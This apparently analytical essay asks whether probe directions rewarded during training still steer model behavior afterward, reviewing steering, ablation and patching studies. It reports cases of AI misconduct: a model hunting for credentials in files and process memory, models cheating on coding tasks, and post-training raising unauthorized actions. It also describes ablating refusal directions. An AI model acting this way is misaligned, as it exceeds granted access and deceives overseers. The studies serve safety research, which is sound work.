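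For comparison, they replaced the last token's activation at that layer and every later one with its value on the correct prompt. Steering achieved 82% of the resulting gain on translation in a Llama model, and 54% on putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model. But the steering vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations at that layer. When shortened to that length, they had almost no effect. Replacing the activation at that layer alone with its value on the correct prompt also produced less than 2% of the gain.

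Adding the vector was effective at making the Llama model produce Spanish, but it worked through a mechanism that the model's own activation at that position did not trigger. Steering can therefore have a high success rate even when the direction has almost no effect at its natural size. Shih and colleagues chose two settings where steering was strong and examined one token and one layer, so their result does not show how common such cases are.

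They also ran an experiment in which an edit did pass a stricter test. They trained models to write down a running state after each of a series of moves, then changed the internal value of one written state along 16 directions while leaving the visible text alone. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits along random directions. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. An ordinary steering vector also produced the desired next state 64% of the time in the first version, though at most 13% of its squared length lay within those 16 directions.

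A similar test for a truth direction would be to steer the model's activation on a premise toward "true" and then ask the model a question whose answer depends on that premise. If only the model's verdict on the premise changes, steering may just be making the word "true" more likely. If the model also draws different conclusions from the premise, later computation is using the changed value.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

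At small doses, the effect of steering on a concept splits into three factors, each of which can make it weak for a different reason. The derivation in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* starts by marking the words that express the concept. Let rᵢ be 1 for those words and 0 for all others, so that the concept's total probability is P = Σ rᵢpᵢ. Adding up the rates of change for the marked words gives

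dP/dα = Σ rᵢpᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ).

This sum is the covariance of r and g when each word counts in proportion to its probability. Here g = Jw, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Any covariance equals the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

dP/dα = σ(Jw) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jw).

The standard deviation σ(Jw) is the *capacity*, which is large if a push along w changes the logits of likely words by different amounts. It is zero if the later layers don't respond to w, or if they raise every logit equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The *responsiveness*, σ(r), measures how much room the concept's words have to gain or lose probability in this context. Because r contains only zeros and ones, σ(r) equals √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is 50% and about 0.1 when P is 1% or 99%. The *alignment*, corr(r, Jw), is positive if the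 push raises the average logit of the concept's words relative to that of their competitors, and negative if it lowers it.

For example, suppose "cannot" and "won't" each have a probability of 10% and "Sure" has 80%, and a push raises their logits by 2, 1 and 0 per unit of dose. The capacity is 0.64, the responsiveness 0.40 and the alignment 0.94, which multiply to 0.24. A dose of 0.1 should therefore raise the probability of refusal from 20% to about 22.4%, compared with an exact figure of 22.5%.

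To measure how much each factor matters in practice, the researchers steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B along difference-of-means directions for 50 concepts, using 16,000 passages of web text. They compared cases in the top quarter for each factor with cases in the bottom quarter. The concept's probability rose 84% less when only capacity was low than when all three factors were high, and 95% less when only responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering toward a concept could make it less likely.

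Few directions had high capacity, and most of the models' sensitivity at any one activation lay within about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the dimensions available. A random direction overlaps little with these, so it is a weak control for steering as well as for ablation. Anthropic used better control vectors, built from pairs of similar sentences on an irrelevant subject, such as a train arriving or leaving. Shih and colleagues found that such controls can change how a steering result is interpreted. Their Llama model responded specifically to the task's own vector, but their Qwen model responded to several structured vectors of the same size.

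Responsiveness limits even successful steering. While the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the gains in probability went to words already among the most likely 2.5%. Random directions gave broadly the same result, so the limit seems to come from the context rather than the choice of w. Alignment also depends on context. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", steering toward green had more than three times as much capacity at the last word as at earlier ones, but its alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Steering at "green" had a 3.2 times larger first-order effect on the answer than steering at the last word, although it was seven tokens further back. Steering only at the last token could therefore miss most of a direction's influence.

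These experiments defined the concept as a list of words that appeared in texts expressing it and never in neutral ones. This definition suits refusal better than honesty, because a lie doesn't have to contain any particular word. The formula extends to later tokens by adding up the effects at each position, but only along a text fixed in advance.

### When training changes the starting point

Changes in responsiveness can distort the result of any test run after training. Suppose training on a truthfulness reward raises the probability that a model answers "true" to a true statement from 50% to 99%. In the two-coordinate model, the slope of that probability is 2a·P(1 − P), which falls from 0.5a to about 0.02a. Steering looks 25 times weaker even though the causal share a has not changed. The same happens if training makes a behavior very rare, as developers hope to do with toxic replies.

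With only two possible answers, certainty lowers capacity as well as responsiveness, because the standard deviation of the logit changes also weights each word by its probability. The slope therefore falls by the factor P(1 − P) rather than by its square root. This means a measured drop in capacity doesn't prove that the later layers have stopped responding to the direction.

For one-word answers, the simplest solution is to measure the logit, whose slope stays at 2a. For longer replies that a judge has to classify, the researcher can select prompts on which both the original and the trained model sometimes show the behavior. When the behavior has become nearly universal, steering against it more strongly can also help, since there is more room to reduce it than to increase it.

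The effect of a steering dose can depend heavily on the prompt. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) made pairs of physics videos in which one video showed enough to answer a question and the other hid the outcome. They calculated a direction from the difference in mean activations and used it to steer video models toward abstaining on the answerable videos. With the standard prompt, a dose of 10 raised abstention in Qwen3-VL-8B from 0% to 1%. When the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the same direction and dose raised abstention from 11% to 54%.

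Pramono and colleagues interpret this as a gate that blocks abstention at the output under the standard prompt. Low responsiveness may explain much of it without a gate. On the log-odds scale, going from 11% to 54% is a rise of 2.25, and the same rise would take a starting rate of 0.1% to just under 1%. Their other two models fit this explanation quite well:

| Model | Abstention with the standard prompt | Rise in log-odds | Abstention when told to admit uncertainty | Rise in log-odds |
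|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 1.9 | 25% → 39% | 0.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 13% → 50% | 1.9 | 16% → 50% | 1.7 |

They describe the gate as partial in Gemma, but measured in log-odds, Gemma responded more strongly under the standard prompt. The conversion to log-odds is rough because these are rates over many videos, not the probability of one answer. A Qwen rate rounded to 0% can't rule out a real gate. Whether or not the gate is real, testing Qwen with only the standard prompt would have missed a large effect.

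The effect also depended on which videos the direction came from. In Qwen, directions from videos with a blocked view raised abstention to an average of 75% on other kinds of video, while those from chaotic scenes raised it to only 15%. On chaotic scenes, the chaotic direction raised it to 70%. A retest should therefore include the kind of text the developer used to derive the rewarded direction, because otherwise poor transfer may look like lost influence.

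On factual questions, the effect of steering also depends on the starting point. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward admitting ignorance on questions they had answered wrongly. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's answers had varied across repeated samples, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept giving the same wrong answer. Random directions also affected the varying answers more than the consistent ones, but their effects were much smaller.

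### The most accurate direction is rarely the best one to steer with

Rewarded directions often come from probes, which developers choose for their accuracy. Sadeghi and Becker asked whether the most accurate direction is also the one that steers best, using a family of directions that runs from a classifier to the difference of means:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ.

Here δ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance within the two groups. In the two-entry example used for LEACE, where δ = (1, 0), w(λ) points along (1 + λ, −1). At λ = 0 this is (1, −1), which separates the groups best because it discounts the background variation. As λ grows, the direction approaches δ. If only movement along δ affects behavior, a push of length one along (1, −1) has 71% of the effect of the same push along (1, 0). This assumption correctly predicted which part of the family steered best in all the paper's main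 experiments.

Those experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. To make the comparison fair, the researchers scaled each direction to disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. The most accurate directions had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Yet the best steering direction lay closer to the difference of means than to the most accurate direction in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 cases when they repeated the comparison across ten layers.

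This matters more for some concepts than for others. For truthfulness, the most accurate direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well. The directions in this family are all calculated from a formula, so a probe trained by gradient descent could behave somewhat differently.

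A developer who uses an accurate truth probe as a reward should thus expect its direction to steer weakly from the start. The test still needs the probe's direction, because the reward depended on it, but the developer can usefully steer with the difference of means too. If the difference of means steers strongly and the probe's direction doesn't, the model still responds to the concept, and the developer doesn't need to look for a general failure of steering.

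Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found an extreme version of this in *Stories in Space*. They had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy or sad the story was. Linear probes predicted these ratings well from the activations at a single layer, but adding a probe's direction at one layer did not change the ratings. Measurements with probes at later layers showed that the effect disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output. Directions computed as differences of means changed the ratings when added at a single layer.

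Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair by later layers. That is plausible, but if later layers corrected any disturbance, they should have corrected the difference of means as well. A probe's direction may instead lie mostly outside what later layers use, so the vector could remain in the residual stream without affecting the later probes, which read different directions. The probe vectors also had length one while the differences of means kept their natural length, so part of the contrast may come from differences in steering strength. Measuring whether the added vector is still present at later layers would help distinguish between these explanations.

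Steering toward sadness also raised ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. These side effects don't necessarily count against a direction, because the concepts are related. But a test should record related concepts too, in case the direction affects behavior mainly through one of them.

### A curve that falls on both sides

A direction can strongly influence behavior and still produce a curve with no overall slope. Anthropic found such a case while studying an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the environment lacked the signing credentials. When the model pointed this out, the user replied that the model had managed before. The model then searched the files for access tokens and tried to extract them from another program's memory.

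A learned feature that the researchers labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched, yet strong positive steering with this feature suppressed the search. This was often because the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and declined to continue. Negative steering also suppressed the search, but without refusals, and the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. The effect appeared at steering strengths well below those at which the text degenerated, so incoherence does not explain it.

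In some other settings, moderate steering made the bad action more common and stronger steering made it less common again. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the content of a risky action and a negative judgment of it, so a small increase would make the action more salient and a larger one would trigger refusal. The supporting evidence is modest. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature all represented negative, agitated emotions, but the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. The behavioral result doesn't depend on this explanation because the researchers measured refusals separately.

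The earlier example with three opening words shows how a test of such a curve can give the wrong answer. "Sure", "However" and "Sorry" could instead stand for continuing by ordinary means, searching for credentials and refusing, with the unsteered model starting at the table's dose of 2.25. The probability of searching would then be 32%, and steering by one unit, positive or negative, would reduce it to 24%. The estimated slope would be exactly zero, so a test for a steady rise or fall would indicate that the direction has no causal role. A test with only a positive dose would indicate that the direction inhibits searching. Neither test would record the rise in refusals from 9% at the lower dose to 67% at the higher one.

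A researcher can avoid this by counting each kind of response separately and testing several positive and negative doses. The same precautions matter when comparing models, especially since Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed over post-training. In the three-way example, training might move the model's starting point from a dose of 1.25 to 3.25 without changing how any logit responds to steering. The probability of searching would be 24% at both points, but its slope with respect to dose would change from +0.14 to −0.14.

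## Comparing the same direction before and after training

Suppose steering along a truth direction shifts a model's answers half as much after training as before. The later layers may respond less to that direction, the model may now represent the concept along a different one, or any training run of that length might have had the same effect. One measurement from each model isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but adding a second direction and a third model usually is.

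### Two directions and three models

The original direction, w₀, is the one whose readout the developer rewarded. To get the refitted direction, w₁, the researcher applies the same recipe to the trained model's activations, using the same layer, texts and labels. The researcher then runs the same intervention along both directions in the models from before and after training, with the same prompts and doses.

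In the earlier example, the model's activation is (c, 0) and its logit is 2h₁ before training adds a second copy of the concept. Here w₀ = (1, 0) and w₁ = (1, 1)/√2, and a is the causal share of the first coordinate after training. Each entry below is the change in the logit per unit of steering.

| Direction | Original model | Trained, a = 1 | Trained, a = 0.5 | Trained, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
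| Original, w₀ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Refitted, w₁ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| New part of the refitted direction, u | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A researcher who tested only the refitted direction would miss the switch, because w₁ overlaps with w₀ and has the same effect in every column. Subtracting the overlap and rescaling to length one leaves the new part,

u = [w₁ − (w₀·w₁)w₀] / ‖w₁ − (w₀·w₁)w₀‖,

which here is (0, 1). Its effect grows as the original direction's effect shrinks, so it shows where the influence went.

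The third model is a control that gets the same number of updates on the same prompts, but its reward doesn't use the readout. Suppose steering along w₀ changes the logit by 2.0 per unit in the original model, 1.4 in the control and 0.6 in the trained model. The direction's effect fell by 70% in the trained model, but it also fell by 30% in the control. Relative to the control, the readout reward reduced the effect by 57%. The control should also show the behavior about as often as the trained model does, because any intervention has less effect on a behavior that has become very rare or nearly universal.

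The control needs the same prompts because fine-tuning on narrow data can itself shift a model's activations, even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of random web text. Adding the average difference in activations to a fine-tuned model made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. Removing the difference made the model worse on that data and better on unrelated text. Such a shift may well have a component along w₀ whatever the reward was. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the shift. Narrowly fine-tuned models may also be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, according to the paper, so a small trial run might not predict what a readout reward does in a full one.

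A small angle between w₀ and w₁ does not show that the direction still drives behavior. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared directions for three concepts before and after reinforcement learning on programming problems, in one model that could cheat during training and a control model that could not. In both models, every refitted direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, and the paper concluded that the original directions were still valid probes. That conclusion is reasonable for reading the concepts. But if an activation holds both copies of a concept from the start, w₀ and w₁ are the same direction throughout training, and the causal share of the first coordinate can still fall from 1 to 0.

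### Reading the pattern of results

The comparison only makes sense if intervening on the original direction changed the model's behavior before training. If it did, and now only the refitted direction has that effect, the concept has moved. The model still uses the concept, but the reward has been based on a copy that no longer affects behavior. The developer could replace the probe with a refitted one, although further training might move the concept again.

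If both directions fail the intervention test while their readouts stay accurate, the readout may have lost its causal role. The blinded weights described earlier would produce this result in a model with no second copy. But a causal role spread over many directions can produce it too. Suppose the model represents truth along ten perpendicular directions, one for each of ten topics, and its later layers read only the direction for the topic at hand. The difference of means over all topics points equally along all ten, and its readout separates true from false statements perfectly. Yet ablating it removes only a tenth of the component those layers read for any one statement, so the logit falls from 2 to 1.8. Refitting the direction separately for each topic, or erasing the whole concept, would reveal the dependence that ablating the averaged direction misses.

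A refitted probe can also fail because probes often pick up directions that have little effect on the output, as *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* found. A difference of means is therefore worth refitting as well.

If both the original and refitted directions work, the original direction has kept at least some of its role at that layer. Comparing effect sizes before and after training shows how much, since a direction can still work at half its former strength. If only the original direction works, the usual cause is a bad refit. The new probe could have learned the old direction, so with enough data it should read the concept at least as well as the old probe.

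### What the feature-reward experiment measured

In the best-known use of readouts as rewards so far, published in February 2026, Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false claims. One probe found factual claims in a long answer, and another estimated whether each claim was false. When that estimate reached 0.7, the model was prompted to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, scored the response. These reward probes took their input from a frozen copy of the original model, and language-model judges checked that the text was readable and specific.

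The full system, which includes the detection probes and picks the best of 32 candidate corrections, produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 35 came from leaving the corrections in the answer, which led the model to make fewer false claims in the rest of it. Another 13 came from the errors that the corrections resolved, and the other 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. The same detection and correction procedure reduced the untrained model's false claims by about 31%.

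Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations. For each detected error, the model wrote 32 candidates, a majority vote decided whether to correct or retract, and the probe picked the highest-scoring candidate of that type. These are averages over three random seeds, with the single-sample result for comparison:

| How the candidate was chosen | Errors fixed | Errors correctly retracted |
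|---|---|---|
| Probe reading the original model | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| Probe reading the trained model | 22.9% | 32.4% |
| One sample, no selection | 16.5% | 35.7% |

The source of the activations made almost no difference, and Prasad and colleagues conclude that training preserved the probe's ordering of the candidates. They used the probe to score finished text and did not change any activations while the model was writing, so the result is evidence about ranking, not about the direction's causal role.

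It is also a fairly weak test of the ranking. In the trained model, selection raised the combined rate of fixed and retracted errors by only about 3 points, from 52% to 55%. In the original model, choosing among 32 candidates had raised it from 17% to 31%. Training had evidently made most candidates good enough that choosing among them with the probe helped less, so the probe's ranking could have become noticeably worse without lowering the success rate much. A worse ranking would have shown more clearly in the number of fixed errors, but part of the gain there may come from the vote rather than the probe.

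The readout was likely to survive here because the reward came from a frozen copy and the two models remained close. On factual claims, their next-word distributions differed by less than 0.02 nats per token on average.

Prasad and colleagues use "interventions" to mean the corrections and retractions that the model writes. Their published experiments include no ablation, patching or steering, even in Appendix G, where they look for the mechanism behind these corrections and retractions. There, they fed texts from both models into the original model, took its layer-24 activations, reduced them to five main components and grouped the tokens by similarity. The false claim, the decision and the correction formed separate groups within one branch in the trained model's texts but were scattered in the original model's texts. Because all these activations come from the original model, the analysis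 describes what the trained model writes and can't show how its layers produce it.

### Ablating a probe that has no single direction

Running those tests would take more than one subtraction, because the reward probes are attention probes. The correction probe has 32 heads. Each head gives every token a weight and then averages what it reads from the tokens. Leaving aside a rescaling of each activation, the score for class c is

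s(c) = Σₖ Σₜ αₖₜ (vₖ(c)·hₜ), with αₖₜ = exp(qₖ·hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(qₖ·hⱼ),

where hₜ is the activation at token t. The vector qₖ determines which tokens head k attends to, and vₖ(c) determines what counts toward class c. The probe distinguishes five outcomes, such as a fixed error, a failed fix and a new error, and turns the five scores into probabilities.

Only the differences between the scores affect those probabilities. With 32 heads and four independent differences, up to 128 directions determine the result. Projecting all of them out of every token would make the five scores equal for every text, so the probe would always give each outcome a probability of 20%. This is equivalent to setting a linear readout to a constant. The retraction probe has 8 heads and three outcomes but reads two layers, so making its output constant would require projecting out up to 16 directions in each layer.

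Ablating all 128 directions would also remove anything else they carry. The ablation needs a control that removes 128 random directions with similar variance. A researcher could instead steer along the gradient of the probe's score, although that gradient differs for each token and text. The difference of means between successful and failed corrections is easier to test because it is a single direction, but it is not quite what the developer rewarded.

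The reward probe reads a correction after the model has finished writing it, when the activations it reads can no longer affect that correction. The intervention therefore has to run while the model is writing, and the outcome to measure is the share of errors the model fixes. The original model fixed only 4% of errors with a single sample, so an ablation could lower that rate very little. Steering toward better corrections would probably be more informative in that model.

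Prasad and colleagues already have a model that could serve as a rough control. They trained Gemma for 2,756 updates to imitate the graded corrections and retractions used to fit the reward probes. This model learned from the same kind of text without a readout reward, though the training method was different and only one run was evaluated. It made about as many false claims in ordinary writing as the original model, while the full system built on it made 39% fewer.

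### Preference training on probe scores

Wehner and Fritz's experiments would be much easier to test because they used linear probes. In October 2025 they compared three sources of labels for preference training on Gemma-3-1B: a text classifier, one toxicity probe, and the average of ten probes. The held-out probes in this table were trained on other replies from the original model and were not used in the preference training. The new probes were trained on the model's activations after preference training.

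| Source of the preference labels | Toxic replies after training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

These AUCs are correlations, so they don't show whether the model used the distinction between toxic and harmless replies when generating text.

The new probes in the last column did worse than the held-out ones in every row, although they could have learned the same directions. They probably had too few toxic examples. Wehner and Fritz trained each original probe on 500 replies. If they used the same number for the new probes, only about 55 of the replies from the model trained with the classifier would have been toxic. An AUC of 0.770 may therefore reflect a badly fitted probe more than a change in the model. Wehner and Fritz also collected activations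 while each model wrote its own replies, so both the models and the texts differed between rows.

The gradient penalty had an even smaller effect on behavior relative to how well probes could still read toxicity. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. Newly trained probes still reached an AUC of 0.957 to 0.973. These results make it hard to tell whether the penalty changed the model's use of toxicity at all.

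Still, the preference experiment includes all three models needed for a proper comparison. The classifier-trained model is a natural control because it learned from the same prompts and its toxicity fell by a similar amount. But the experiment lacks interventions along the probe's direction at layer 20 in each model. Wehner and Fritz report that probes trained on different samples pointed in quite different directions, so any single probe's direction may have had little influence even before training. They also standardized the activations before fitting, which can leave a direction with very little variance to ablate. A test would need far more than their 100 evaluation prompts, since only 11 to 23 of the replies were toxic.

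### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have ablated, patched or steered a direction both before and after training that used the direction's readout as a reward, though several come close. *Anatomy of Post-Training* taught Llama-3.1-8B artificial traits, such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, by altering 5% of the training data, then subtracted a concept score from the reward to suppress them. The traits became much less common, but the experiment measured only how often replies showed them. The same paper also compared the effect of steering with a refusal vector before and after training. The effect fell in models whose training had involved steering, which is a different kind of pressure from a reward on the readout.

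Two posts on the forum LessWrong are relevant but do not fill this gap. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* mentions a companion experiment with fine-tuning, in which probes were again accurate but ablating their directions was ineffective. But the post covers probes only at the time of fitting, and it lists how this mismatch changes during training as future work.

*Emotion steering moves cheat* (June 2026) is weaker evidence than its headline suggests, and it does not compare a direction before and after training, because the experiment did not train the model. The word "trained" in the post refers to the probe. Gemma-2-2B was given an impossible coding task on which it could fake a passing result. It cheated 26% of the time without steering, 44% when steered toward calm and confidence, and 4% when steered the other way. Subtracting a probe's direction changed the rate by about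 0 or −9 percentage points on average, depending on which language model judged the replies. The author puts the uncertainty in each comparison at 20 to 25 percentage points. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models.

The better causal evidence comes from ordinary post-training, in which no readout served as a reward.

### Truth directions stayed and refusal directions changed

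*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports most of the experiments in the grid. It compares the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two models derived from it. One had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. The other was Meta's Instruct model, which had gone through all stages of post-training. Neither of these two was trained from the other, so they are not successive stages of a single run.

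Du and colleagues found that the base model's truth direction and the trained model's own direction both work after training. In each model, they computed a difference of means from five sets of statements and steered with it on a sixth. They added or subtracted the whole difference, a natural dose because it is the distance between the average true and false statement. They then measured the resulting shift between "TRUE" and "FALSE" as a fraction of the largest possible shift. Averaged over the six sets, the base direction achieved 0.74 in the base model and 0.78 in the Instruct model, where the Instruct model's own direction achieved 0.76. In the fine-tuned model, the base direction and the model's own direction both achieved about 0.8.

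The old direction did slightly better than the refitted one in 11 of the 12 comparisons. This may be because the interventions differed in strength, since the distance between the two averages can vary from model to model and the experiment did not equalize it. Scaling both directions to the same length would show whether this explains the result.

Du and colleagues also exchanged whole activations between models. When they put the base model's activation on a true statement into a post-trained model that was reading a false one, the answer almost always moved toward "TRUE". Patching from a post-trained model into the base model often failed. They conclude that the base model's representations of facts still work after post-training, but that post-training also adds new ones the base model can't use. The layers and tokens where patching mattered hardly changed, and maps of its effect had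 a correlation of at least 0.98 between the base and Instruct models on every set of statements.

The results for refusal were very different. Du and colleagues ablated a direction at every layer on 100 harmful requests and added it on 100 harmless ones. The figures are the percentages of replies that began with a refusal.

| Intervention | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
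| Harmful requests, none | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Ablate the base model's direction | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Ablate the model's own direction | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmless requests, none | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Add the base model's direction | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| Add the model's own direction | 59% | 100% | 100% |

In the Instruct model, the base direction fails both tests and the refitted one passes both. The ablation results don't show that the concept moved, because ablating the base direction had lowered refusals by only 4 points in the base model, leaving little effect to lose. The evidence for a change comes from addition, where the effect fell from 58 points to 8. However, that test used only one dose per direction, and the Instruct model might need a larger one.

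The fine-tuned model shows why steering alone is not enough to test whether a model needs a direction. Adding the model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request, but ablating that direction left 79% of its refusals in place. The direction was sufficient to cause refusal but mostly unnecessary for it, which would make sense if other directions carried the same signal. The truth experiments used steering and exchanged whole activations but did not ablate the truth direction, so they don't show whether the later models need it.

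Du and colleagues tried candidate refusal directions from every layer and token position and kept the most effective one. This gives each model's own direction an advantage over one chosen in another model. That advantage can't fully explain a gap as wide as the one between 1% and 95%, but it could easily explain a smaller one. A test of a rewarded direction should fix the layer and position in advance, or choose them on separate prompts.

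The contrast is consistent with when the models learned each concept. The base model could already judge statements true or false, while post-training teaches reliable refusal. This is mildly encouraging for truthfulness rewards, but none of these models was trained with a reward on the truth readout itself.

### Toxicity after preference training

An older experiment comes closer to rewarding a direction during training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity probe on the last layer of GPT2-medium. They generated the rejected replies for preference training by shifting the model's activations along the gradient that raised the probe's toxicity score. The preferred replies came from the unaltered model. The probe therefore influenced which texts the model learned to avoid, but its score was never used as a reward.

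Before training, subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Preference training lowered it to 0.208. Training barely changed the weights, and the neurons that write most strongly along the probe's direction remained. They were less active because small changes across earlier layers had shifted the activations away from the region that switches these neurons on.

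Lee and colleagues then selected the seven neurons most closely aligned with the probe and multiplied their input weights by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, with no loss of fluency. The path from these neurons to toxic words had evidently survived training. This is good evidence that training can stop a behavior by changing what comes before a direction while leaving the model's response to that direction largely intact.

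Scaling the seven neurons tenfold is less informative about how much the direction matters in ordinary use, because the increase is so large. Scaling seven random neurons by the same amount would be a useful control. Lee and colleagues also subtracted the probe's direction only before preference training, so the comparison lacks the matching result from after training.

The follow-up paper *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* took the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe in each of several models before preference training and set their activations to the values they had after it. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Turning the same neurons up can restore toxic text, so reviving a behavior through a set of neurons doesn't show that training suppressed it mainly through them. A researcher could apply the same patch to a single rewarded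 direction by running both models on the same text and giving the original model the trained model's readout along that direction. This would show how much of the behavioral change passes through the direction.

### Features whose effects changed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports the broadest causal finding about post-training. Researchers cut transcripts off just before the model did something it shouldn't have, then had both the pretrained model and the final one continue them. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user had authorized became more common over post-training, while deception and destructive actions became somewhat less common.

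The researchers tried to trace these shifts to individual learned features, with little success. Features' causal effects often changed during training, and the researchers found no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and the change in how strongly it was active. Anthropic doesn't say how many features changed or by how much, and these features were not rewarded directions. Some of the apparent changes in effect could also come from changes in how often the behaviors occurred, since that affects how much any steering can do.

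A little arithmetic shows why activation levels alone would be a poor guide when effects change. Suppose a direction contributes s·r to a logit, where r is the readout measured from a neutral point and s is the slope that steering estimates. With subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after training, the contribution changes by

s₁r₁ − s₀r₀ = s₀(r₁ − r₀) + r₁(s₁ − s₀).

The s₀ term is the change a researcher would predict from the readouts and the original model's steering results. If the readout doubles from 2 to 4 while the slope falls from 1 to 0.25, the predicted change is an increase of 2. The other term is −3, so the contribution falls from 2 to 1. Someone monitoring only the readout would conclude that the concept's influence on the model had doubled, when it had halved.

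Anthropic had more success with the training data. It ran simple text searches for phrases or commands from the misbehavior and sometimes found examples in which training had reinforced very similar actions.

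## How large a loss the tests can detect

Training may remove only part of a direction's influence, and a test that would detect a complete loss can miss a partial one. The smallest loss a test can detect depends partly on the model and partly on the researcher's choices, including what they count as a change in behavior.

### Yes-or-no outcomes and graded ones

Take a true statement (c = +1) in the model with two copies of the concept, where z = 2[a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂] and the clean logit is 2. Interventions on the first coordinate change the logit to

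- 2 − 2a after ablation,
- 2 − 4a after patching from a false statement,
- 2 − 2aα after steering by −α.

All three effects are proportional to a, so if training halves the causal share, each effect halves too. If the researcher records only which answer the model prefers (the sign of z), the measured effects are no longer proportional to a. Ablation leaves the preferred answer unchanged when a is below 1 and produces a tie when a = 1. Patching reverses the answer when a is above 0.5, and steering does when α exceeds 1/a. The numbers in parentheses are the probabilities of answering "true", which start at 0.88.

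| Causal share a | Logit after ablation | Logit after patching | Steering dose α that reverses the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (0.50) | −2 (0.12) | above 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 (0.73) | 0 (0.50) | above 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 (0.86) | 1.6 (0.83) | above 10 |
| 0 | 2 (0.88) | 2 (0.88) | none |

A count of reversals under patching would miss a fall in a from 1 to 0.6 and would make a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 look like a complete collapse. Probabilities are much better, but they slightly distort the size of a loss. Halving a from 1 to 0.5 reduces the effect of ablation from 0.38 to 0.15, which looks like a loss of 61%.

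Between 0.5 and 1, patching reverses the answer but ablation doesn't. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealized model that the two interventions depend on different quantities. Patching depends on how much a component differs between two inputs, while ablation depends on how much it contributes on one of them. Here the difference is 2 and the contribution is 1, so the patch is twice as strong.

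Real prompts differ in how strongly the model prefers its answer, so the number of flipped answers rises somewhat gradually with the size of the intervention's effect. If the clean logits were spread evenly between 0 and 4, lowering them all by 1 would flip a quarter of the answers, and lowering them by 2 would flip half. But the count also depends on the model's confidence. If training doubled every clean logit, lowering them by 2 would flip only a quarter of the answers, and the direction would seem to have lost half its influence.

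Counting only flips can even rank directions in the wrong order, making a concept direction seem less influential than random ones. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a harmfulness direction and along 20 random directions of the same length. The harmfulness direction moved every reply's margin the same way, by 2.1 on average at the lower dose, but it flipped no replies because it moved them toward the side they already favored. The random directions pushed margins toward zero, and the strongest of them flipped more than 60% of the replies whose margins were small.

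### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a behavior appears in 60% of the original model's replies and ablation cuts that to 30%. To find out whether training has weakened this effect, the researcher needs four conditions: both models, each with and without ablation. If every condition uses its own prompts, the number needed in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four conditions] / d²,

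where p is the rate of the behavior and d is the difference between the two ablation effects. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

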